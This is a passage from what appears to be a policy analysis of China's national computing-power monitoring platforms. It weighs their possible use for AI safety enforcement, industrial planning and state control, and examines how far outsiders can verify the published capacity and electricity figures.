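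The government could still choose to use the platforms for safety. If China required developers to safety-test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, officials could use the capacity figures to list the data centers large enough for such a run, then ask those centers for job records and customers' names. This would take less work than inspecting every data center in the country. It would require new legal duties, and also better coverage, because the list would otherwise leave out two-fifths of national capacity, too much for effective enforcement.

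An international agreement would be harder to support, because other governments would have little reason to trust readings from a platform that the Chinese state controls, nor would China trust one run by the US. Baker and colleagues look for evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. They propose security features in chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors that measure electricity and other physical signals. They also suggest whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

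China's figures could serve as the declaration that such methods would check. That would help inspectors, who need to know what a country claims to have before they can look for discrepancies. But checking the figures would be difficult. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, although whistleblower and interview programs could start with relatively little preparation.

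### The evidence for industrial planning

Industrial planning is a better explanation for the platforms than safety. CSET's translators described MIIT's 2023 action plan as industrial policy, and the government's more recent targets are for expansion. According to China Daily, MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030 targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power by the end of the decade, about four and a half times the June 2026 total, and a cumulative 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure.

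The government also wants smaller companies to use more AI. He Baohong of CAICT mentioned "computing banks" and other services that would make it easier for them to get computing power. Economic Information Daily reported that Bank of China and its partners promised at least 300 billion yuan of financing for the industry by 2030, including support for at least 100 major AI data centers. Planners and lenders need to know which data centers have customers, but not whether a customer's model could help someone build a weapon.

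Planning can still give the state influence over AI development. If officials could send scarce computing power to the companies they preferred, they could decide which models got trained first. This is the second use that Sastry and colleagues described, and it wouldn't require any interest in safety. It is a distant possibility. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), Gao Wen told a conference in July that the network would begin to coordinate jobs over the next five years, either within companies or between companies that had agreed to cooperate. Moving work freely among many providers could take one or two decades. In the meantime, officials have more direct ways to favor a company, such as subsidies, loans and approval for its data centers.

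### State control and intelligence

USCC also applies its argument about pooled data to intelligence and the military, and expects both to benefit from China's data policy. The report covers data markets and registration, and doesn't claim that either computing platform serves the intelligence agencies. Applying its argument to the platforms is therefore speculative, though not unreasonable, because pooling records carries similar risks whatever the records describe.

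The risk to companies depends on how detailed the data is. A province's total capacity reveals almost nothing about any one company. Daily records like Xiamen's are more sensitive, since a sudden rise in a start-up's use of AI chips could reveal that it was training a new model months before the model's release. A competitor with access to the records, or an official with an interest in a competitor, could learn this. Sastry and colleagues warned that monitoring could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommended limiting it to very large clusters and using methods that reveal as little as possible about the computing work.

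No public account of the Chinese platforms describes such limits. But the platforms may add little to the state's legal powers, because Chinese data laws already give it broad control over companies' data. The platforms could still make the information faster to get and easier to search, which matters if officials want to watch thousands of companies at once. A state-owned cloud company could also provide much of the same information if the authorities asked.

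### Whether outsiders can check the figures

Foreign researchers can't confirm most of the published numbers, because neither agency releases a list of data centers or fully explains how it counts. USCC describes similar problems with figures for data exchanges, some of which conflict or mix annual and cumulative totals. It also notes that China canceled some official economic statistics in the early 2020s and banned unflattering private estimates. These problems are reasons to treat the computing figures with caution, but they aren't evidence that anyone has falsified them.

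Satellite images can help locate large data centers and estimate their size. They are less helpful for identifying AI chips, because most large data centers contain mainly general-purpose machines, as Sastry and colleagues note. Electricity use is another check, but the available figures don't match well. People's Daily put the consumption of China's computing centers at 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, while the International Energy Agency had estimated 100 terawatt-hours for data centers in 2024. Consumption in the eight national hubs grew by an average of 39.5 percent a year over three years. Even if national consumption had grown that fast in 2025, the Chinese figure would still imply about 122 terawatt-hours in 2024. The two sources may define a data center differently, or the earlier estimate may have been too low. Outsiders can't tell which without figures for individual sites.
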